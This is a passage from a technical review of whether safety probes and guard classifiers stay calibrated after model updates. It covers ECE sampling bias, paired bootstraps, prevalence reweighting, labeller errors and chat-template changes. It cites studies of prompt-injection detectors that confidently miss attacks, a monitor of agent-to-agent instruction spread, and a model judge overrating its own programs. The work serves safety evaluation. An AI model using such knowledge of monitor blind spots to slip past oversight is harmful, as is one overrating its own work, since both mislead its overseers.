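In both studies, the updated model still contained the information needed to separate the classes. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In Shire and Kim's base-to-instruct updates, a probe refitted to the new model typically separated the classes slightly better than the frozen one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly reports that a probe for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, however many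 labelled examples it had. So when a frozen probe's ranking gets worse, the usual reason is that the probe's direction no longer fits the updated activations.

Even after hostile fine-tuning, a frozen probe can still rank inputs well but classify them poorly at its old threshold. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful examples and found that a frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995 in 72 tests, but its accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or lower in 49 of them.

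### Random noise is a poor stand-in for an update

A limited search turned up before-and-after ECE values for a frozen activation classifier in only one study, and it simulated the updates. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from the last-token embeddings of two Qwen models. They scaled every embedding z to length 1, added noise and rescaled the result:

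z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖,

where each entry of ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (here a noise level, not the sigmoid function).

At a noise level of σ = 0.028, AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. The classifier remained confident. In one set of results, accuracy was 52%, but mean confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73. ECE rose from 1.2% without noise to 22.6% at the highest noise level. (The caption of the reliability diagrams gives 6.1% and 26.9% instead.) Sahoo and colleagues conclude that operators must retrain such classifiers at every model update.

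Noise with σ = 0.02 rotates an embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree the paper states. σ applies to each of the embedding's 896 entries separately, so the noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with 1 for the original embedding. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the rotation is about arctan 0.6. At σ = 0.028, it is about 40 degrees.

The size of the displacement matters less than whether it is the same for different texts. In the LoRA series, 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF moved the average hidden state by 51 standard deviations in length, or 0.8 standard deviations for each of the 4,096 entries, and the probe still did not fail either of Duan's criteria. A real update changes one set of weights that processes every text, so similar texts tend to move together. Much of the effect on the scores is a common shift, which does not change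 their order.

Independent noise has no component shared across comments, so w·ε can raise the score of one comment and lower that of a nearly identical one. The average score in each class need not change, but the scores within each class spread out and the classes overlap more. If the noise in the scores has τ times the original standard deviation within a class, the gap between the class means, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by a factor of √(1 + τ²). Under normal distributions, this lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82 for τ = 1 and to 0.55 for τ = 10, because the noise destroys information that real updates mostly preserve.

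Sahoo and colleagues also tried moving every embedding by the same fixed vector, which resembles an update more closely than the other kinds of noise they tested. By their formula, this should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and hardly affect AUROC. But they report that AUROC fell to about chance, as it did with the other kinds of noise. They do not explain why, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

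The paper acknowledges its basic limitation in an appendix, which says the simulation "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms", but the abstract and conclusion are less cautious. The paper's other main claim is that alignment training makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. This claim rests on comparing a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the models differ in size as well as training. The results from the refitted probes on real post-trained models suggest the opposite.

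The simulation does show that a probe's confidence can stay high even when the probe can no longer extract useful information from its input. Logistic regression has no mechanism for detecting unfamiliar activations. If the noise increases the magnitude of w·z, the predicted probability moves closer to 0 or 1, whether or not the classification is correct.

### What happens to the probabilities after a real update

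Shire and Kim's tests on real updates use the same prompts and labels before and after, so the share of unsafe prompts cannot change. A calibrated probe's average probability equals that share. If an update raises all the scores, the average probability rises above the share, and the ECE is at least as large as the difference. Shire and Kim do not draw the inference, but a common shift large enough to disturb the threshold must also damage probability calibration if the probe was calibrated beforehand. If the probe's scores were too low beforehand, an upward shift could improve its calibration.

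On a test set that was half harmful and half safe, 97.5% of the prompts that scored above the threshold were harmful before the Mistral update, and 84% were harmful afterwards. The threshold stands for the same stated probability in both cases, so this is a large change in what a high score means. The ECE can't be calculated from these figures because the prompts' exact scores are unknown.

The false-positive rate can stay on target even when the probabilities are wrong. This happens when only the unsafe scores fall, as in the last row of the invented example at the start.

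The closest direct evidence comes from another anonymous study that Shire and Kim summarise, on probes that predict when a model that handles images and text will make a mistake. Post-training mostly shifted the probes' scores together, which preserved their ranking but changed the probabilities. Duan's recorded ECE values could answer the question for safety probes if Duan published them.

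## Can the calibration statistic itself create the appearance of drift?

The calibration statistic can easily create the appearance of drift. A perfectly calibrated classifier will show an ECE of about nine percentage points on average when tested on 60 outputs, but only about 0.9 when tested on 6,000. An evaluator who used the large set before fine-tuning and the small one afterwards would therefore report a roughly tenfold increase in ECE even if calibration had not changed. Changing the bins, the probability being binned or the share of unsafe items in the test set can have a similar effect.

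### Why small samples inflate ECE

Suppose a bin holds n outputs, the classifier's confidence in each is p, and p is the right probability. The number of correct verdicts still varies by chance, so the bin's accuracy differs from p by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n). If ECE averaged these differences with their signs, they would tend to cancel across bins. It averages their absolute values, which cannot cancel. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so

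expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1−p)/n).

With confidences spread evenly over five bins from 0.5 to 1, the formula gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Mean confidence in the bin | 12 outputs per bin (60 in all) | 1,200 outputs per bin (6,000 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.65 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 9.1 | 0.9 |

The inflation grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs. Going from five bins to 15 multiplies it by about 1.7.

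Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed the effect by simulation. They gave a perfectly calibrated classifier the score distribution of a real image classifier, then computed ECE on samples of 200 items with the usual 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero. They also found that the inflation is worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. When a bin's true gap is several standard errors wide, sampling noise almost never reverses the sign of the measured gap, so taking the absolute value makes little difference.

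*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, reports a measurement consistent with this. For a badly calibrated model, the average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 and 0.240 in samples of 500, a difference of only 0.023. But ECE varied considerably between individual samples of 50, with a standard deviation of 0.038.

Using equally large test sets before and after fine-tuning removes most of the false drift, but it also hides some of the real drift. For example, if the measured accuracy in a bin has a standard error of 5 points, and the classifier goes from perfectly calibrated to 5 points off, the measured absolute gap between confidence and accuracy will on average be 4.0 points before fine-tuning and 5.8 after. The measured gap grows by only 1.8 points, although the real gap grew by 5.

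### Debiased estimates and a calibrated null

The correction is simplest for squared gaps. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the accuracy, and the data give an estimate of that variance. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse an estimator from meteorology that subtracts it:

Σ_b (n_b / N) × [(conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)],

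where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N the total. If 8 of 12 outputs with a confidence of 0.75 are correct, the squared gap is 0.007 and the correction 0.020, which leaves −0.013. A negative value looks odd but only means that the observed gap is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. Kumar and colleagues prove that the uncorrected estimator needs a number of samples proportional to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs a number proportional to its square root.

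For the ordinary ECE they propose a rougher correction. The evaluator repeatedly draws a new accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution around the observed accuracy, recomputes the ECE each time, and subtracts the average increase. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster. Both versions leave some of the inflation because they start from an observed accuracy that already includes sampling error. By the normal approximation, the correction removes only 41% of the inflation for a perfectly calibrated classifier, so the 9.1 points in the table would become about 5.4.

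The evaluator can check this more directly by simulating a calibrated classifier with the same scores. For each output, the simulation keeps the observed confidence and marks the classification correct with that probability. The evaluator then computes the ECE of the simulated results and repeats the process a few thousand times. In the 60-output example, about one simulated ECE in twenty would exceed 14 or 15 points, so a measured ECE of 12 would be no evidence of miscalibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) requires a comparison with such a "calibrated null" when an evaluation reports the worst ECE among several groups, because picking the worst inflates the figure further. Among ten perfectly calibrated groups of 60 outputs each, the highest ECE would be around 14 points.

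The raw ECE is a poor basis for a significance test without this comparison. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on it reject well-calibrated models too often. A small debiased ECE doesn't establish that a model is calibrated either, since *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a formal test for calibration, found no clear relation between debiased values and the test's results.

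### An interval on the difference

Drift is a difference between two ECEs, so the uncertainty that matters is that of the difference. If both policies answered the same prompts, the evaluator can estimate it with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test set holds, with replacement, and take both policies' outputs for each drawn prompt.
2. Compute the two ECEs with the same bins, and subtract.
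3. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Pairing the policies' answers by prompt helps because a prompt that is hard to judge with one policy's answer is often hard with the other's, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Resampling whole prompts also prevents several answers to one prompt from counting as independent evidence.

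*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) used this procedure to compare two measures of a model's confidence in its own answers. The interval for the difference in ECE excluded zero in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The other four came from a benchmark with 466 usable questions, where the differences were in the same direction but the intervals included zero.

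Bootstrapping does not remove the inflation in ECE, because each resample adds chance variation to a sample that already has some. Resampled ECEs therefore tend to be higher than the original. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses a smoothed version of ECE, notes that a bootstrap interval need not contain the estimate it accompanies. When the samples from before and after fine-tuning are the same size, much of the inflation cancels in the difference between their ECEs. This does not happen with 6,000 outputs before and 60 after, so the evaluator should first cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one or compare each ECE with its own calibrated null.

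### Bins, and the probability that goes into them

Using more bins inflates the measured calibration error, but using too few hides real errors. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls these problems statistical bias and binning bias. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the binned error cannot exceed the true error, because overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with finer bins. They used 25,000 images, so inflation is unlikely to explain the difference.

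When errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin, a shift in the policy's scores can change the measured calibration gap and look like drift. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 10 points too high between 0.6 and 0.7 and 10 points too low between 0.7 and 0.8, and the evaluator uses one bin for the whole range. If the old policy's outputs fall equally in both halves, the measured gap is zero. If three quarters of the new policy's outputs fall in the lower half, the measured gap is 5 points, even though the average absolute error is 10 points for both policies.

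Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of items, which had less bias than equal-width bins in every comparison they made. This suits guard models, whose scores cluster near the ends of the scale and would mostly fall into one or two equal-width bins. They also propose a method that uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This method is less suited to a before-and-after comparison because it may give different numbers of bins for the two policies. It seems safer to fix the bin edges once, using both sets of scores combined, and to repeat the comparison with a few other numbers of bins. If the drift appears with only one number of bins, it is probably an artefact.

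A separate choice concerns what goes into the bins. Many studies use the confidence in the predicted label, which *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) defines for two classes as max(p, 1 − p), a number between 0.5 and 1. Others use the probability of "unsafe", which runs from 0 to 1. The first definition puts outputs with unsafe probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 in the same bin, and this can hide exactly the kind of error that matters after a change of policy:

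| Invented example | Outputs | In fact unsafe | Score minus unsafe share | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe probability 0.9 | 100 | 80 | +0.10 | 80 |
| Unsafe probability 0.1 | 100 | 0 | +0.10 | 100 |

The classifier overstates the risk by 10 percentage points throughout, so the ECE of the unsafe probability is 0.10. But its confidence in the predicted label is 0.9 on all 200 outputs, and 180 of those labels are correct, so the ECE of the predicted label is zero. A study that used one definition before fine-tuning and the other afterwards would report drift even if the classifier's scores and errors had stayed the same.

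### What a pooled figure hides

Errors also cancel or disappear when an evaluator pools different kinds of input. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which outside text, such as an email, contains instructions meant to take over the model that reads it. One test set combined 778 harmless documents with 60 that contained injected scams or misinformation. A version of Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, had a seemingly good ECE of 0.062 on the full set but an ECE of 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone.

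If m attacks get scores near zero in a test set of N items, they can add at most m/N to the pooled ECE, however confidently the detector passed them. Here m/N is at most 60/838, or 0.072. The pooled ECE is 0.062, close to that maximum, so the missed attacks probably account for nearly all of it. With ten times as many harmless documents, the same misses would add less than 0.01.

However, Biswas computes the 0.907 only on items whose true label is "attack", so it is the average of 1 − p over the attacks, not a calibration error in the usual sense. A detector that gave every document a score of 0.072, the share of attacks in the set, would be perfectly calibrated but get 0.928 on this measure. The 0.907 does show that the detector gave the attacks very low scores, which is a detection failure that calibration statistics are not designed to measure.

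Biswas's headline measure also needs careful interpretation, because the detection threshold limits how low it can be. The measure is the average of 1 − p over missed attacks, and it was at least 0.99 for every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to compute it. The three main detectors' thresholds, set for 1% false alarms on harmless prompts, were between 0.004 and 0.028. Any attack these detectors missed must have scored below the threshold, so their measure could not have been lower than 0.972.

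To find a badly calibrated subgroup, an evaluator should divide the outputs by something known without the label, such as request type, language or response length, and measure calibration within each group. Searching for the worst group and measuring it on the same data would exaggerate its calibration error. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) avoids this by learning the groups first, then fixing them and measuring their calibration gaps on held-out examples with bootstrap intervals. Many of the large gaps it found had intervals that excluded zero, so they were not just artifacts of the search.

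### When every score is zero or one

The more certain a guard is of every verdict, the closer its ECE comes to its error rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined an extreme case, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were zero or one, so its ECE can differ from its error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. ResponseGuard, which Na built to give a verdict without reasoning, got about 17% of verdicts wrong but had an ECE of only 4.3%, because it was less confident where it made more errors.

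Harder prompts in the test after fine-tuning would therefore raise such a guard's ECE on their own. Reporting the error rate and the share of scores at zero or one alongside the ECE lets readers see this. Moving the threshold hardly helps such a guard. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The reverse can happen when the scores collapse to a value below 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that ECE is deceptively low if that value matches the average accuracy. If a guard assigns 85% confidence to every prediction and its accuracy falls from 85% to 80% on a new policy's outputs, its ECE rises from zero to 5 points, even though its scores were just as uninformative before the drop.

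### Prevalence: caused by the policy or chosen by the evaluator?

A change in the share of unsafe outputs miscalibrates a classifier even when its error rates stay the same, as the log-odds formula shows. Whether this counts as drift depends on what changed the share. If both policies answered the same sample of real prompts and the fine-tuned one complied with more harmful requests, the policy caused the change, and the miscalibration will also occur in production. If the evaluator tested the old policy on ordinary traffic and the new one on a benchmark of attacks, the change is an artefact of the evaluation. For a classifier that labels prompts, any difference in the share of unsafe prompts between two test sets comes from the evaluator or the users, since the policy does not write the prompts.

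Benchmarks rarely contain the same proportion of attacks as real traffic. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), another study of prompt injection, pooled 41,981 attacks with 5,630 harmless items, so attacks made up 88% of its test set. For this reason, it reports results for each dataset as well as pooled results.

Biswas's results appear to contain an artefact of this kind. The detector that had an ECE of 0.062 on the first type of injection had an ECE of 0.159 on a second type, which makes the model translate or encode its answer. Both test sets used the same harmless documents, but the second had 150 attacks instead of 60. The detector gave both types of attack very low scores, averaging 0.093 for the first and 0.003 for the second. With 60 attacks of the second type, the ECE would have been about 0.07, so most of the apparent deterioration comes from the number of attacks.

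Reweighting both test sets to the same prevalence of unsafe items removes the effect. If a set has an unsafe share of π and the common prevalence is ρ, each unsafe item gets the weight ρ/π and each safe item gets (1 − ρ)/(1 − π). The evaluator then computes each bin's mean score, unsafe share and size from the weighted counts. In the invented example below, the classifier gives scores of 0.64 and 0.04. The old test set is 10% unsafe and the new one is 50% unsafe. With 10% as the common prevalence, unsafe items in the new set get a weight of 0.2 and safe items get 1.8.

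| | Old set | New set | New set, reweighted to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.64: unsafe / safe | 64 / 36 | 320 / 20 | 64 / 36 |
| Scored 0.04: unsafe / safe | 36 / 864 | 180 / 480 | 36 / 864 |
| Unsafe share at 0.64 | 64% | 94% | 64% |
| Unsafe share at 0.04 | 4% | 27% | 4% |
| ECE of the unsafe probability | 0 | 0.256 | 0 |

Any drift that remains after reweighting has a cause other than prevalence. If the policy itself changed the prevalence, the evaluator should report both the unweighted figure, which describes what the operator faces, and the reweighted figure, which helps explain it.

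After reweighting, the 1,000 outputs in the new set carry roughly as much information as 610 unweighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw². Reweighting is impossible when a set has no safe items or no unsafe ones. It can correct for a change in how many items are unsafe, but not for a change in what kinds of unsafe items there are.

Landesberg and Narayan held the test data fixed and varied the mix of the calibration data. They estimated how often people preferred the first of two answers, which was 51% of the time in the test data. When they calibrated a judge on data where that rate was 30%, the estimate was 14 points too low, and when it was 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. A competing method, which counts the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and corrects the count for known error rates, was off by less than 0.7 points throughout. But when the calibration data matched the test data,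 its typical error was more than three times that of the calibrated scores (0.032 against 0.009).

### The transport test

ECE can be avoided altogether if the question is whether a classifier's scores are right on average. Landesberg and Narayan propose a test for this. An evaluator labels a random sample of the new policy's outputs and subtracts the calibrated score f from each label y (1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, in a safety setting). If the calibration transfers on average, the mean of these residuals should be zero apart from chance. The test statistic is

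z = mean(y − f) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals. An absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For example, if 18 of 100 labelled outputs are unsafe, the scores add up to 11 and s is 0.3, the mean residual is 0.07 and z is 2.3. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies at once and lowered the level for each to 1.25%, which requires an absolute value of about 2.5, so this result would not have counted.

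Small samples do not inflate the mean residual, because the residuals keep their signs and can cancel. Calculating it also requires no choice of bins. Its sign shows whether the classifier understates or overstates the risk. In a separate experiment where GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), meaning that the model overrated its own work.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which is enough to catch a large error, such as the 0.31 they found for their deliberately unhelpful policy. With s = 0.3, the mean error must be at least about 0.12 for the test to detect it four times out of five with 50 labels, or about 0.06 with 200. A policy that passes could therefore still have a mean error of several percentage points, which may be as large as the prevalence of a rare harm.

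The test also misses errors that cancel:

| Invented example | Outputs | Sum of scores | In fact unsafe | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 80 | +0.05 |
| Scored 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 120 | −0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The total is exactly right, even though low scores understate the risk by half, high scores overstate it, and the ECE is 0.08. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge the problem and suggest testing the residuals within each tenth of the scores. This needs far more labels, because each test uses only a tenth of the sample and running ten tests requires a stricter significance level. Adding a single test of whether the residuals rise or fall with the score would need fewer labels and would detect the pattern in the table.

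A classifier can fail the transport test without any drift if its scores were never well calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that calibration looks too good on the data used for fitting and recommends a separate test split. If an evaluator compares the new policy with a figure from the fitting data, calibration will appear to have worsened after the fine-tuning, even though the miscalibration was already there. Running the transport test on held-out outputs of the old policy as well provides a fair baseline.

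### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose a guard was right on 90% of the outputs in one confidence bin, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 85%. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of labelled outputs in that bin, for each policy, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / 0.05² ≈ 680.

Five such bins need about 3,400 labels per policy. Detecting half the fall, from 90% to 87.5%, takes about 2,500 labels in each bin. Comparisons between policies with a few dozen responses each, such as those by Liu and colleagues, can therefore reveal only very large differences. Roelofs and colleagues also needed large samples in their simulations. They measured the root-mean-square gap, which is at least as large as the ordinary ECE, and needed more than 10,000 samples to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably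 detect only errors above 10%.

Detecting a change in a classifier's operating point takes no less data than detecting a change in its calibration statistic. To detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 safe outputs per policy.

Two designs reduce the number of labels needed. In the first, a probe scores the same labelled prompts before and after an update, and only the prompts on which its verdict changes provide information about the difference. If 6% of verdicts go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 220 prompts are enough to detect the resulting five-point fall in overall accuracy. In the second, the evaluator uses scores to choose which outputs to label, since scoring takes almost no effort compared with labelling. If only 2% of outputs fall in the bin of interest, a random sample would need 34,000 outputs to include 680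 of them. The evaluator can instead score all the outputs, pick 680 at random from that bin and label only those. This sampling is valid because calibration concerns the share of unsafe outputs at a given score, but an overall ECE from such a sample must weight each bin by its share of all the outputs.

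## Can the labels or the test set-up create the appearance of drift?

Both the labels and the test set-up can create the appearance of drift. If the labeller misjudges the fine-tuned model's outputs, a well-calibrated classifier will look miscalibrated. If the chat template changes along with the weights, the template change alone can shift a probe's scores. These errors are systematic, so a larger sample does not remove them, and a confidence interval for the measured change can exclude zero even when that change is an artefact.

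### A labeller's error counts against the classifier

Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 outputs from the adapted policy a score of 0.05, and 50 of them are unsafe, so the score is correctly calibrated. The labelling model labels all 50 correctly but also labels 10% of the safe outputs unsafe. It marks 50 + 95 = 145 outputs as unsafe, or 14.5%, so the classifier seems to understate the risk almost threefold.

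In general, if the labeller marks a share t of the unsafe outputs and a share f of the safe ones as unsafe, a true unsafe share of p appears as

m = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

The labeller's false alarms distort low scores most, and its misses distort high ones:

| True unsafe share | Measured, if the labeller flags 10% of safe outputs | Measured, if it misses 10% of unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
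| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 85.5% |

Labelling errors can distort the measured true-positive rate even more. If a classifier flags 40 of 50 unsafe outputs and no safe ones, its true-positive rate is 80%. Counting the labeller's 95 false alarms as unsafe outputs lowers the measured rate to 40/145, or 28%.

A labeller that makes the same errors before and after the adaptation does not create drift by itself. As long as p, t and f stay the same, so does m. The danger is that t and f differ between the two policies' outputs, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that they do. In that study, people labelled 6,642 responses by four open-weight models to harmful requests, most of them disguised by jailbreak attacks. The researchers then compared the human verdicts with those of four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3. On responses to undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier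 agreed with people 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B had written the response and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. (The groups averaged about 137 responses, so chance may explain part of that difference.)

These accuracies are close to chance, but they don't describe ordinary outputs, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This saved labour but left out the obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of these responses (22%) harmful, although its text gives the percentages for the wrong groups.

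The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In the example above, precision is 50/145, and 14.5% × 50/145 gives back the true 5%. This ignores unsafe outputs that the judge missed. Solving the formula for p covers both kinds of error:

p = (m − f) / (t − f).

Either correction requires human labels on a sample of the adapted policy's own outputs. At low scores, the estimates made from those labels must also be precise. If the evaluator estimates f at 12% when it is actually 10%, the corrected share is 2.8% instead of 5%.

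### Incoherent text that a guard calls unsafe

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports an extreme case of labeller error. Paul made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used labels from Llama-Guard-3-1B to test whether the adapters' weights predict how often the adapted model complies with harmful requests. Paul made ten of the adapters without training, by writing a direction in activation space directly into the LoRA matrices, and with these the model only repeated tokens. Llama-Guard marked 99.4% of this text as unsafe. When Paul had GPT-4o label 300 of the responses, it labelled none of them harmful.

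Without the second pass, Paul would have reported that these adapters make the model dangerous. Including six of them would also have raised the rank correlation between the weights and harmful compliance from 0.72 to 0.84.

The guard's role determines whether its mistake is an artefact. Paul used the guard as the labeller, so the apparent harm was an artefact. If the guard were the frozen classifier under test, and reliable labels came from another source, a false-positive rate near 100% would be real drift, and the operator would see those false alerts in production.

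The two labellers roughly agreed on adapters that still produced sentences. For adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, compliance rose by 15 percentage points under the guard's labels and by 11 under GPT-4o's. Some of the guard's misses would cancel in a before-and-after comparison. For example, all 17 misses in the category of hate and violence came from two prompts, and the base model also complied with those prompts. Three misses would not cancel, because they occurred only in the adapter with the longest harmful training. In two of these, the model declined the request and then offered related help. GPT-4o, Paul's second labeller, is also a language model, so some of its verdicts may be wrong too.

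Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can cause a milder version of the problem. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small chat models on tasks such as ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3 8B judged many of these answers unsafe, although a bare letter gives the user nothing harmful. In the table, each fine-tuned version is the one most accurate at its task:

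| Share of answers to 1,840 harmful questions that Llama Guard flagged | Before | After ARC | After BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4b | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8b | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the rise after ARC to lost coherence, although it looks like a loss of safety. The guard flagged more outputs as perplexity rose, so they recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model (here GPT-2). A calibration study can compute its result with and without degenerate outputs. If the drift disappears without them, the evaluator should have people label those outputs before attributing the drift to the classifier.

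The definition of "unsafe" also has to stay the same between calibration and testing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored a one-billion-parameter Llama model after each epoch of training on Alpaca. From the first epoch to the fifth, the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell, while the share that a second judge classified as compliant rose. Both trends can be correct, since an answer can engage with a harmful request without containing anything dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, provided the model had tried to comply. An evaluator who calibrated a guard under one definition and tested it under another would measure the difference between the definitions, which could look like drift.

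### Labellers can agree and still be wrong

A common safeguard is to use several automatic labellers and trust the verdicts on which they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with a concordance score, 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that call an output harmful and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people. Their mistakes also overlapped, and a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the judges share. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy would have been the same in both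 cases.

Labeller errors can also hide real drift if the classifier makes the same errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs with a score of 0.05 are unsafe before fine-tuning and 150 are unsafe afterwards, and both the classifier and the labeller miss the extra 100. The labeller marks 5% as unsafe both times, so calibration seems perfect. This is a risk whenever the labeller comes from the same base model as the classifier or was trained on the same labelled data.

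Labels can measure the same thing as the classifier's score. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined DonkeyRail, a classifier meant to catch malicious instructions that spread from one email-writing agent to the next. DonkeyRail scores a reply by how much wording it shares with the emails the agent has retrieved. In the stored test data, a reply was labelled malicious if and only if it contained a fixed phrase from the original instruction, so the labels also measured copying. DonkeyRail's AUROC against those labels was 0.998.

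Xiao then ran new experiments in which a reply counted as malicious only if the next two agents carried out the instruction it passed on. DonkeyRail's AUROC was 0.76 when the negatives were replies that failed to spread the instruction, and 0.53 when they were legitimate replies. The old and new replies came from different systems, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. But anyone still using the phrase as the label could not have seen the problem, because none of the new replies contained the phrase.

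### Blind relabelling in a single batch

The evaluator can prevent some labelling artefacts by shuffling the original and fine-tuned models' outputs together and having one labeller judge them all without seeing which model wrote each output or how the classifier scored it. A labeller who knows that an output comes from the fine-tuned model may look harder for harm in it, and one who sees the classifier's score may be influenced by it.

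Labelling the old and new outputs in a single batch matters because labelling standards change over time. Companies update hosted models without notice, which is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* left proprietary models out of the policies it tested. A hosted model used as the labeller can change in the same way. An evaluator should therefore relabel the old outputs, even if labels from the original calibration exist. If relabelling raises the unsafe share among old outputs with a score of 0.05 from 5% to 9%, the four-point rise comes from the labeller, since neither the outputs nor their scores have changed.

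Blinding won't work on a model that answers in single letters, because the labeller will easily recognise it. Blinding also doesn't prevent mistakes that the labeller makes on one policy's style of writing. To find those mistakes, the evaluator needs people to check a random sample of outputs from each policy, including outputs on which all the automatic labellers agree.

Human labels also contain errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers checked 90 of the labels they had bought from a labelling service and agreed with 95% of them. But a labeller who wrongly marks 5% of safe outputs as unsafe nearly doubles the measured share of unsafe outputs at a score of 0.05, from 5% to 9.75%. At low scores, a second person should probably also judge every output that the first labeller calls unsafe.

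### Chat templates and system prompts

Chat models expect input in a particular template, with markers around each turn and often a default system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message). A new release may change both the markers and the system prompt. Such a change affects even a probe that averages hidden states over the user's message alone, because each token's hidden states depend on all the tokens before it.

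In the first phase of their study, Shire and Kim fed the bare prompt to both models, so the input format could not change. The price is that the instruction-tuned models read prompts in a form that their users would rarely send. In the second phase they used each instruction-tuned model's own template, and in three of the nine comparisons the format changed with the weights:

| Update | What else changed | False-positive rate, multiple of the old rate | Same for safe prompts worded to sound dangerous |
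|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Default system block added | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Default system text changed | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tune | Raw text replaced by a chat template | 5.9 | 10.4 |

This table includes both updates in that phase that at least doubled the false-positive rate. The three multiples in the last column are the largest of the nine, while the four later post-training steps, which kept the format, stayed between 1.0 and 1.14. This pattern suggests that the format change may have caused the increases, but does not prove it, because updates that change the template are often larger in other ways too.

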